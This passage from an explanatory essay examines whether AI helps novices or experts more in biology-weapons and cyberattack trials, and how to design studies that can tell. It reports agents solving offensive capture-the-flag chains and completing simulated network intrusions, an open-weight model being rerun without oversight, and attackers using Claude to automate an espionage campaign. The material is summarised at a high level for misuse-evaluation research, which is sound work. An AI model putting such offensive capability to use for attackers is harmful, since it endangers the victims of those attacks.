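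If this is right, the generalists gained more on any scale of measurement, because they started behind and caught up. This assumes that the specialists would have done better without AI, which seems very likely, but nobody measured it because every team had the model. There were also very few teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the teams finished in random order, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Ordinary differences in talent between the six biologists, or between the six people operating the model, could also produce this outcome.

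Anthropic also ran a trial in which five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user, planned a hypothetical attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Based on all its evidence, the company judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced teams of experts and improve their chances of success, but that it could not replace most world-class specialists. It said this judgment was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

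Judgments like these rest on few people. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, fewer than ten experts may have taken part in that model's tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have reached the second threshold, but objected that no outside organisation had checked the evidence.

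### Why separate trials can't be compared

Whether experts or novices seem to gain more from AI depends on which trials are compared. Doctoral biologists with Mythos Preview earned 1.7 times as many marks as those with only the internet. Their gain seems larger than that of Active Site's novices, who were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, but smaller than that of the novices who worked at a computer, who became 3.4 times as accurate.

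The comparison mixes up several things:

apparent difference in gain = effect of skill + effects of the task, the model, the time allowed, the alternative to AI and the scoring

Comparing separate trials does not test for an interaction, because the results give no way to separate the first term from the rest. In the earlier example, novices gained 21 points and experts 9 in one setting, while novices gained 4 and experts 13 in the other. If one team tests only novices in the first setting and another tests only experts in the second, a reader who compares their results will conclude that novices gain more (21 points against 13). If the teams swap settings, the reader will conclude that experts gain more (9 points against 4).

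Anthropic's figures show how much trial conditions matter. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than biologists using the older Opus 4.5, but probably not because the newer model was worse at virology. The Opus 4.5 trial had different participants, who had four days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 participants had three. If these differences are enough to reverse the order of two models from the same company on the same task, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of skill by comparing undergraduates in a Boston laboratory with doctoral biologists writing a procedure.

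The computer-based study has no scores for experts with AI, and as of late 2026 there also appears to be no published trial in which trained biologists did the same laboratory work with and without AI. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of experienced researchers, but these had no comparison group to show how much the AI contributed. Active Site has suggested extending its method to other skill levels, such as doctoral students, and Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of the role of laboratory skill.

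Time is probably a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as building some of the leading biology benchmarks, but took four people more than a year. By then, the models in the trial were a generation behind. A trial of experts would be harder still, because there are far fewer of them to recruit and their time costs more.

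## What computer security trials show, and what changes when the AI does the work

OpenAI's comparison of biologists with students has a larger and more recent counterpart in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people with different levels of skill to attack computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial of 157 people, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants worked on capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and prove they succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag.

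### Two levels of skill in one trial

Half the participants could use AI models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half had no AI. Everyone faced three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that followed an attack from start to finish.

RAND wanted to learn about attackers below the level of expert offensive researchers, so the trial had no expert group. It compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. This technical group was closer to the students with relevant training in the biology trials than to the specialists.

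On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited.

Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but this difference is very uncertain. If the two tiers were about equal in size and about a fifth of participants completed the easiest chain, its standard error would be roughly 13 points. The result would then be compatible with anything from novices gaining 38 points more to novices gaining 12 points less. A trial would need many more people to settle the question.

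The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the help a member of the public would have got, which is less than the models could have given. Refusals may also have hindered novices more than technical participants. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people at a 24-hour university competition and found that 91% of refusals occurred in the chats of people with little experience of using AI for security.

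### Help with getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than simply making them better at every step.

This fits cognitive load theory, since a beginner who doesn't know where to start has the most searching to do. It also helps explain why AI can improve early steps without producing many completed attacks. In the model of a multi-step task, a novice who gets past the first few steps still has to succeed at all the rest.

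Part of the pattern may arise because real gains on later questions are difficult to detect. Every participant attempts the first question, but only those who get through the early questions reach the later ones, which are also likely to be harder. Comparisons on later questions therefore involve only a few people, most of whom fail.

If onboarding uplift is real, it matters more for the number of attackers than for their success rate. A person who would have given up after ten minutes may keep going, and trials don't measure how many people would start an attack only because AI made the first steps easy. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers.

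In a smaller experiment, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks that a low-skill attacker might try. Some had code written by AI models from mid-2025 and others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further through a task on average (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The gain was no longer significant when Che and colleagues instead estimated the effect for each task and pooled the eight results. They estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would outdo one without it, where 50% means no difference.

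Che and colleagues also report that performers below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this narrowing could have happened even without AI, because people who did badly on one attempt through bad luck would tend to do better on the next.

### Comparing only the people who finished

In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. Neither figure was statistically significant. A more basic weakness is that the figures compare only people who finished, and AI changes who finishes, so the finishers with and without AI may not be alike even though participants were assigned at random.

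Suppose 40 novices work without AI and 40 with it. Without AI, four finish, taking four hours each. With AI, four who would have finished anyway take two hours each, and seven who would have failed alone take six hours each. AI has halved the time of those four, but the average time among finishers has risen from 4 hours to about 4.5, so AI appears to slow novices down.

The error can also make AI look faster than it was. If refusals made slower participants give up, only the quick ones would remain among the finishers with AI. On the easiest chain, AI had a larger effect on the share of novices who finished (18 points against 5), so the novices' figure is probably less reliable. Comparing the share of all participants who had finished after each hour would preserve the benefit of random assignment because it leaves no one out.

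### One competition, two headlines

The largest set of results on AI and security skill comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in November 2025. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, all facing the same 36 challenges. An agent is an AI system that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaged these ratios. It also compared the typical time teams took on the challenges they solved.

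| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Weaker teams seem to gain most from AI in the first column of results, and stronger teams in the second. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* emphasised that the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasised speed, and reported that low-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. The accounts also differ on the average team's speed. Hack The Box's report puts AI teams 43% ahead on speed among all teams that solved anything, while Help Net Security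 describes them as marginally slower.

Neither reading is good evidence about who gains. Hack The Box sorted teams by where they finished, so a beginner whose agent did very well counted as elite. Speed also helps a team finish near the top, which may be why the fastest agents appear there. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI tier had only about six teams.

The shrinking ratio is partly a ceiling effect. Where human-only teams solve 60% of the challenges, AI teams can solve at most 1.67 times as many. The best human team solved all 36, four more than the best AI team. Ratios also make small gains among weak teams look large.

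Teams also chose whether to use AI, by entering one of two separate events. The AI event offered credits worth $50,000 to its top three teams, according to *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by an entrant who came fifth. People who had built or set up an agent for such a contest were probably more skilled than the casual entrants at the bottom of the human-only table, which would inflate the overall ratio of 3.2.

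It is also unclear what counts as a team in these comparisons. 0ca solved nothing by hand and only launched the agent and told it to continue when it stopped. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes entering the human-only event alone and finishing in the top four. In such cases, comparing "AI-augmented teams" with "human-only teams" means comparing an agent and its supervisor with one person.

Hack The Box concludes that companies should train their staff to direct AI agents, and it sells such training. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as a cybersecurity training company and reports that it launched a product for testing AI agents. The company therefore had a reason to prefer the finding that AI helps people with expertise, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

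### When an agent solves the challenge

RAND soon gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Participants in the original trial had failed at the harder chains even with eight hours and a chatbot. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get past processes that had stopped responding.

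Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks of this kind. If they are right, the user's skill no longer affects the result of such tasks, and the line that relates skill to performance with AI is flat. In the regression equation, b₂ + b₃ is then zero, so b₃ = −b₂, and novices gain more than experts by exactly the amount they were behind without AI. This is levelling on any scale of measurement, because the novices catch up completely.

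The retest supports this claim only indirectly. The researchers ran the agents themselves, so they did not observe whether novices would choose a suitable tool, start it correctly and notice when it had stalled. One model also built on another model's progress on the same system, which saved time and money. The retest also changed two things at once, since the models were newer and worked as agents instead of chatbots.

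Tang and colleagues' competition helps to separate these two changes. They gave participants a chat assistant with Claude models and ran four kinds of agent with the same models on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent ran for about four hours, cost about $95 and would have come second among the human teams. Part of the problem for the human teams was how they used the assistant. People often pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", and many gave the model too little information. Agents found the information themselves. The quality of the model still mattered a great deal. The best agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it ran on the weakest model.

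Student competitions have given a similar result. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, compared entries in which people steered a model step by step with entries that relied wholly or partly on agents. The entries that used agents completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. However, students chose their own approach, and the organisers gave extra credit for autonomous ones.

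Later models can complete much longer attacks. At the start of 2026, the International AI Safety Report held that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

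In August, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that a Chinese model had completed the same 32 steps in one of ten attempts, after evaluators gave it initial access to the network. Its developer has since released the weights, so people can run it on their own machines, where no company can close their accounts. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The operator needs money and patience to keep trying, but little skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that, in tests of seven models, larger computing budgets improved results by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator.

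### What a skilled user can still add

Capture-the-flag challenges leave out much of what an expert might contribute. The organisers choose the target and plant a weakness in it, so participants don't have to decide what is worth attacking or whether an attack is possible. Participants also know that an attack worked as soon as they find the flag, whereas real attackers must judge for themselves whether they have reached anything valuable.

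Data from ordinary work suggests that these contributions still matter when an agent does most of the execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions by people Anthropic rated as novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or above. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

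Most of the difference lay between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject was enough to get most of the benefit. These figures don't measure uplift, because nobody in the data worked without AI. They may also exaggerate the role of expertise, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a person could look more expert just because the session went smoothly.

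Tang and colleagues report that the developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. It then solved two of them, which moved it from second place to first. In one case, someone with relevant experience stopped the agent from repeating a failed approach, supplied a file it could not download and prompted it to look more widely. Some of the improvement may have come from simply trying again, because the developers knew in advance which challenges the agent had failed, and Tang and colleagues did not report what another attempt without help would have achieved.

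Expertise did not guarantee good judgment. Competition participants, including experts, usually ran the assistant's suggestions immediately and rejected fewer than 1% of them after review.

An attacker's skill probably matters most against systems with competent defenders. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker of low to medium ability who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker succeeded where victims had neglected basic security, but failed repeatedly against well-protected systems and moved on to easier ones. AI let this person work at a scale that would previously have required a larger and more skilled team, but it didn't give them the ability to adapt when a plan failed. The attacks took place in January and February 2026, and a stronger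 agent might have adapted on its own.

Anthropic's records of misuse suggest that a different kind of skill matters. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity. The attackers' technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. The score combines the model's contribution, the attacker's intent and the harm done, so it isn't a clean measure of what AI added. Claude graded sophistication from the attackers' prompts, and the sample included only people Anthropic had caught.

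In the most serious case, the attackers built a system around Claude that let it carry out many stages of an espionage campaign by itself, while they kept control of the strategy and the final removal of data. Setting up and directing agents also takes skill, though not the traditional skill of a hacker.

### When the remaining skill decides who gains more

Suppose an agent completes a share a of tasks alone, whoever starts it, and that when it fails, the user rescues the attempt with some probability. The success rate with AI is then a + (1 − a) × rescue rate. Subtracting the unaided success rates and comparing the two users gives:

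expert's gain − novice's gain = (1 − a) × (difference in rescue rates) − (difference in unaided success rates)

Experts can rescue the agent only on tasks it fails, and they gain more than novices only if those rescues outweigh their entire original lead. In the table, experts rescue 40% of failed attempts, as the developers did in Tang and colleagues' study, and novices rescue none. The other numbers are invented.

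| Task | Agent alone | Novice without → with AI | Expert without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts often succeed unaided | 70% | 5% → 70% (+65) | 50% → 82% (+32) |
| Experts almost always fail unaided | 20% | 0% → 20% (+20) | 2% → 52% (+50) |
| The same hard task with a better agent | 95% | 0% → 95% (+95) | 2% → 97% (+95) |

Novices gain more from the agent on familiar tasks, although experts using it still do better. Experts gain more on tasks that are hard for everyone, as long as the agent fails often and the experts can help it. This advantage disappears once the agent rarely fails, as had happened on RAND's harder challenges by mid-2026, when agents solved them all.

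Attacks on actively defended systems may still resemble the second row. In RAND's challenges, nobody tried to detect or stop the intruder, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, reports that agents outperformed most professional testers on a live network, which is a more realistic setting. But that experiment compared agents with professionals, so it can't show how much more a professional would achieve with an agent than a novice would.

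## Study designs that can detect a difference in gain

To find out whether experts gain more from AI than novices do, researchers have to test both groups with and without it. They measure everyone's skill before the trial, sort people into skill levels and give AI to a random half of each level. They calculate the gain at each level and test whether the gains differ. RAND's security trial and OpenAI's 2024 study of biologists and students both had the four groups this requires.

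Randomising separately within each level matters most when one level is small. If researchers assigned each of 20 experts by coin toss, the split would be 13 to 7 or more uneven about a quarter of the time. Randomly assigning exactly half of each level to each group avoids this.

### Why two separate tests are not enough

Researchers often test the gain separately for novices and experts, and conclude that novices gain more if only the novices' gain is significant. In *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman reports seeing this mistake twice in a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper.

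A study can find a statistically significant gain for novices but not for experts without showing that novices gained more. *The difference between models drive time vs fatality edition* (Wheeler, 2025) gives figures for two statistical models that can also illustrate this for novices and experts. Suppose AI raises novices' scores by 0.5 and experts' by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if AI made no difference, is 0.01 for novices and 0.13 for experts. But the two gains differ by only 0.2, with a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. A difference at least this large would arise about half the time even if both groups gained equally.

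Separate tests can also miss a real difference. If novices gained 0.3 and experts lost 0.3, with the same standard errors, neither result would be significant (p = 0.13 for each), but the difference of 0.6 between them would be (p = 0.03).

The mistake can easily produce a false finding. Suppose both groups truly gain the same amount and each group's test has an 80% chance of detecting it. In 32% of trials, one test will be significant and the other won't. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, cites this mistake as one reason so many small studies report interactions.

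### How many people the test needs

Testing directly whether novices and experts gain different amounts takes many more people than testing the average gain. In a trial with equal numbers of novices and experts, each group provides half the data, so the estimate of its gain has a standard error √2 times as large as that of the average gain. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the average gain.

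The power of a trial is the chance that it gives a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. When a trial compares the gains of two equal-sized groups, the difference between the gains has twice the standard error of the average gain, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people. If the difference is also half as large as the average gain, detecting it with the same power takes another four times as many, or 16 times in all (*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2023).

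In an exam question from Gelman's 2018 post, a study has 80% power to detect a main effect, and the interaction is half as large. The study's power to detect the interaction is only about 11%, because the interaction is 0.7 times its standard error. If researchers ran 1,000 such studies, about 108 would report a significant interaction, and about four of those would have it in the wrong direction. All 108 would exaggerate its size at least 2.8 times, because smaller estimates would not be significant.

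Other writers give different multipliers, mostly because they define the size of an interaction differently. According to Baranger's *Interaction analyses* (2019), an interaction half the size of the main effect needs four times the sample, and one a quarter of the size needs 16 times. He compares standardised effects. On that scale, an interaction a quarter the size of the main effect means that the two groups' gains differ by half the average gain, so his multiplier of 16 and Gelman's apply to the same trial. rdoodles' *Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect* (2019) also attributes the disagreement to how researchers code their variables.

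The required sample also depends on the pattern. The table shows how many people a trial needs for 80% power in the earlier invented examples of levelling, amplifying and reversal, assuming that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Pattern | Novice's gain | Expert's gain | People needed to detect the average gain | People needed to detect the difference between gains |
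|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 21 | 9 | 90 | 540 |
| Amplifying | 4 | 13 | 270 | 970 |
| Reversal | 12 | −6 | 2,200 | 240 |

A reversal is easier to detect than an average gain because the two groups' effects nearly cancel out in the average. If the true effects were as large as the averages in the 2025 meta-analysis, about 144 people would be enough to detect the reversal. Education researchers could therefore find large reversals with fairly small experiments, but AI researchers, who expect both groups to gain, usually need far more people.

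### Applying the calculation to the RAND trial

In the RAND trial, novices gained 13 percentage points more than technical participants on the easiest attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues divided their 157 participants equally between AI and no AI. Assume that the two skill levels were also equal in size, which gives four groups of about 39, and that about 40% of people succeeded. The standard deviation of a pass/fail outcome is then √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49, and the calculation is:

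standard error of the difference between gains = 4 × 0.49 / √157 ≈ 0.16

The standard error of the difference in gain is 16 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. If the true difference were 13 points, the trial would have had about a 13% chance of detecting it. It had 80% power only for a difference of about 44 points. A new trial with 80% power to detect a 13-point difference would need (2.8 × 4 × 0.49 / 0.13)², or about 1,800 people.

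If only a fifth of people succeeded, as assumed earlier, the trial would need about 1,200 people. If there were three times as many people at one skill level as at the other, the standard error would rise to about 18 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard of p < 0.005 for new causal claims. Meeting it with 80% power would take about 3,000 people.

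Trials of AI and weapons have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with 8, 30, 57 and 153 participants. The largest, Active Site's laboratory trial, cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, 1,800 people would cost $22 million. The true cost would be lower, since METR reports that most of the expense was fixed. Even so, few organisations could run such a trial, so researchers need designs that yield more information from each participant.

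### Partial credit and repeated tasks

Researchers can learn more by scoring how far people get instead of whether they finish. If the outcome is the percentage of steps completed, with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 13-point difference between gains takes about 460 people instead of 1,800. Partial credit also gives some information when nobody finishes. Che and colleagues used this kind of measure when they counted how many steps further novices got with AI-written code.

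However, giving partial credit can change which group appears to gain more. Suppose that on a 12-step task, AI takes a novice from two steps to five and an expert from 11 to 12. The novice gains 25 percentage points and the expert about 8, which looks like levelling, but only the expert has completed an attack that would otherwise have failed. To judge risk, researchers should use the completion rate as the main outcome and the number of steps completed to help explain it.

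Another design gives everyone several tasks, some with AI and some without. Suppose each person attempts ten pass/fail tasks, five with AI and five without, in random order, and that people's true gains vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The trial then needs about 250 people to detect a 13-point difference in gain between groups, even though they make 2,500 attempts in total. Adding more tasks helps less and less, because the comparison is between groups of people and extra tasks don't add people to either group.

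A design in which each person does some tasks with AI and others without it assumes that AI help on one task does not affect the next. In the customer support study, agents kept some of their improvement when the assistant stopped working. People who learn from AI early in a trial will do better on later tasks without it, so researchers will underestimate the gain from AI. If novices learn more than experts, researchers will underestimate the novices' gain more.

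### Skill as a scale, and the Johnson-Neyman method

Many researchers split people at the median skill score, which loses as much information as discarding over a third of the participants if scores follow a bell curve. Researchers can also misuse median splits to get a significant result. In a hypothetical example from Data Colada, a researcher with a p-value of 0.14 splits the sample at the median of an irrelevant variable and gets 0.048.

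A better method is to keep the full score and fit the regression, in which the gain from help is b₁ + b₃ · aptitude. Researchers can then find the levels of skill at which the gain is reliably positive or negative. The statisticians Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman worked out how to do this in 1936. Their method compares the estimated gain at each skill score with its standard error, which is smallest at the average score and grows towards either end:

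standard error of the gain at score x = (2σ / √N) × √(1 + (x − average score)² / s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among people with the same skill and treatment, and s is the standard deviation of skill. In the reversal example, the gain is 18 − 3 · aptitude. Suppose 400 people take part, with an average skill of 5, s = 2.5 and σ = 25.

| Skill score | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
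|---|---|---|
| 2 | +12 | +4.3 to +19.7 |
| 4 | +6 | +0.7 to +11.3 |
| 6 | 0 | −5.3 to +5.3 |
| 8 | −6 | −13.7 to +1.7 |
| 10 | −12 | −23.0 to −1.0 |

The interval for AI's effect excludes zero for scores below 4.3, where AI reliably helps, and above 9.2, where it reliably harms. Between those scores, it is unclear from the trial whether AI helps or harms. The estimated effect switches from help to harm at a score of 6, but experts with a score of 8 might still gain a little.

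These boundaries depend on the size of the trial as well as on the effect, so they don't mark the points where AI stops helping. With 1,600 people, the uncertain range shrinks from 4.3–9.2 to 5.2–7.1, even though AI's effect on each person is the same.

The ordinary 95% interval also applies to only one skill score at a time. To be 95% confident about all scores at once, researchers need a margin of about 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96. With 400 people and this wider margin, there is reliable help only below a score of 3.7 and no reliable harm at any score.

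The method requires nothing extra except a good skill test, but it assumes that the gain changes linearly with skill. If people with moderate skill gain most, a straight line will misrepresent the pattern and the Johnson-Neyman boundaries will be wrong. Researchers should plot the results and fit a model that allows a curve.

### Recruiting from the extremes

Researchers can estimate the slope b₃ more precisely when participants' skills differ more. If they recruit only people at the two ends of a 0–10 scale, they can estimate it as precisely as they could with three times as many people spread evenly along the scale. However, they have to screen many people to find enough at the ends, and the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as age.

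The more serious drawback is that a trial of extremes can't detect a peak in the middle. In the earlier illustration, a person who knows a share k of a subject gains in proportion to k(1 − k). That product is 0.09 for someone who knows 10% or 90% of the subject and 0.25 for someone who knows half. A trial of the two extremes would show no interaction and would leave out the people who gain almost three times as much.

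Adding a middle group the same size as each of the other two increases the number of participants by half. In studies of misuse, this is probably worthwhile, because people with some university training in biology may gain most and far outnumber specialists.

### Pretests that are reliable and separate from the outcome

An unreliable skill test makes the interaction look smaller than it is. A test with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in skill, shrinks a slope of −3 to about −2.1. The trial then needs about 43% more people to detect the interaction. Degrees and job titles are especially unreliable measures, because a doctorate is weak evidence of whether someone can do a particular task.

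Researchers also need a control group and a pretest that is separate from the outcome. Suppose AI adds 10 points to everyone's score, and one person scores 20 points above average on a pretest with a reliability of 0.7. Part of that lead was luck, so without AI we would expect a lead of only 14 points on the next test. With AI, the person appears to gain 4 points, while someone who began 20 points below average appears to gain 16. This looks like levelling, although AI helped both equally. Comparing people with and without AI at each pretest score, as in the Alibaba experiment, gives the correct gain of 10 points for both.

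A good pretest also makes the estimates more precise. If pretest scores correlate 0.6 with the outcome, adjusting for them reduces the number of people needed by about 36%. But a pretest takes participants' time and may itself teach novices something.

### Creating experts by random assignment

Researchers can separate the effect of knowledge from experts' other traits by randomly choosing who becomes an expert. Günter Daniel Rey and Andreas Fischer did this with 93 students in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*. All the students read an introduction to statistical data analysis, but the "experts" received a version with extra examples and illustrations that made it easier to understand. The students then used a computer program on the subject, with or without explanations.

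Rey and Fischer found a reversal on new problems but not on recall. This doesn't show that the effect is stronger for new problems, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. A trial of 93 people has 80% power to detect a difference between gains only if that difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations.

The method's main limitation is that the expertise is shallow, since someone who has read a better introduction knows only a little more than someone who has read a worse one. AI researchers could go further by randomly giving half of a group of novices several weeks of supervised practice in a harmless laboratory technique, then randomly giving AI to half of the trained novices and half of the untrained ones. This would show whether bench skill makes AI more useful. The training could not give anyone the equivalent of ten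 years of experience, and training people in the dangerous techniques themselves would be irresponsible.

### Following people as they learn

Kalyuga and colleagues compared forms of instruction with the same apprentices as they became more skilled. Learning software now records enough detail to make similar comparisons with thousands of people. In *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026) studied over 5,000 sessions in which middle-school students using a mathematics program asked a human tutor for help by text chat.

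Students ask for help when they are struggling, so a simple comparison of tutored and untutored students can make tutoring look harmful. Vanacore and colleagues trained a model on students' past answers to estimate what each student knew at the time. They then compared tutored students with similar students who attempted the same problems and never used a tutor. Tutoring raised the chance of answering the next problem correctly by about 4 percentage points on average, and students with less prior knowledge gained more. Estimates for individual sessions ranged from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 20.

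This approach shows how gains change as people learn, and it needs no special recruitment. But nobody randomly assigned the tutoring, so the estimates are correct only if the students' records capture everything that affects both asking for help and doing well, and they might not capture a student's mood or determination. Researchers with access to AI logs could strengthen the design by randomly switching the assistant off for some tasks.

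### Pooling trials that share tasks

Ten research teams could each test 180 people instead of one team testing 1,800, as long as every trial includes both novices and experts, with and without AI. Researchers would calculate the difference between novices' and experts' gains from AI within each trial and then average those differences.

The teams would also have to use the same tasks, pretests and scoring, and mean the same thing by uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that definitions of uplift differ. RAND researchers have used the word for any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Security Institute has used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model to the next. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard uplift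 benchmarks for offensive computer security.

Shared tasks go out of date, though. Sperisen and colleagues found that the harder RAND challenges went from almost impossible for people using chatbots to routine for AI agents within months. A pool of tasks therefore has to include some well beyond current models, and researchers have to keep adding to it.

### Scarce experts

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and adding novices only partly makes up for having few experts. Suppose a trial has 40 experts, and about 40% of people succeed at a single pass/fail task. The experts' gain then has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 40 novices as well, the difference between the two groups' gains has a standard error of 22 points. Recruiting thousands of novices would reduce it towards 15 points but not below that.

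The most efficient ratio of novices to experts is the square root of an expert's cost divided by a novice's cost. If an expert costs nine times as much as a novice, the trial should have three novices for every expert. Repeated tasks are particularly useful when experts are expensive because they provide more information from each one.

METR notes that expert teams are also difficult to study because success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure, and because research on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. It recommends starting pilots now and running large trials about twice a year, independently of individual model releases. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial.

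### Skill at using AI

Skill at using AI also affects how much a person gains, so it is an aptitude too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to specify whether participants are experienced with AI, as well as whether they are novices or experts in the subject. It cites Paskov and colleagues' interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials. The interviewees reported that differences in AI literacy were among the problems they faced.

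Ignoring skill with AI can reverse the apparent effect of subject knowledge. Suppose the gain from AI is:

gain = 10 + 1 × subject knowledge + 3 × skill with AI

Suppose the gain from AI rises by 1 for each point of subject knowledge and by 3 for each point of skill with AI. Experts then gain more than novices who are equally skilled with AI. But suppose also that older specialists have used AI less, so that skill with AI falls by half a point for each extra point of subject knowledge. A trial that measured only subject knowledge would then show the gain falling by 0.5 per point of knowledge (1 − 3 × 0.5), and novices would appear to gain more.

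That result would be correct for the people in the trial today, but it might mislead a developer about next year, when the specialists will have had more practice. Researchers can separate the two skills by testing both beforehand. This requires no extra participants if the skills are uncorrelated and about a third more if their correlation is 0.5. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. Researchers could also train everyone to the same standard, or pair each participant with a skilled AI user, as Anthropic did in its biology trials, though results from pairs would describe a team.

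Participants assigned to work without AI can also distort the comparison by secretly using it. Suppose AI adds 20 points for everyone, but 30% of the novices in the control group use it anyway and only 5% of the experts do. The novices' measured gain falls to 14 points and the experts' to 19, so AI appears to help experts more. Testing at supervised sites reduces this risk but makes it harder to recruit busy specialists.

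### Comparing two models when nobody will work without AI

As AI becomes more useful, fewer skilled people agree to work without it. METR's second trial of software developers lost some participants and tasks this way, and METR thinks the most active AI users were probably missing. If more experts than novices refuse, researchers will underestimate the experts' gain more than the novices'. Becker and colleagues also found it hard to measure time on a task when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

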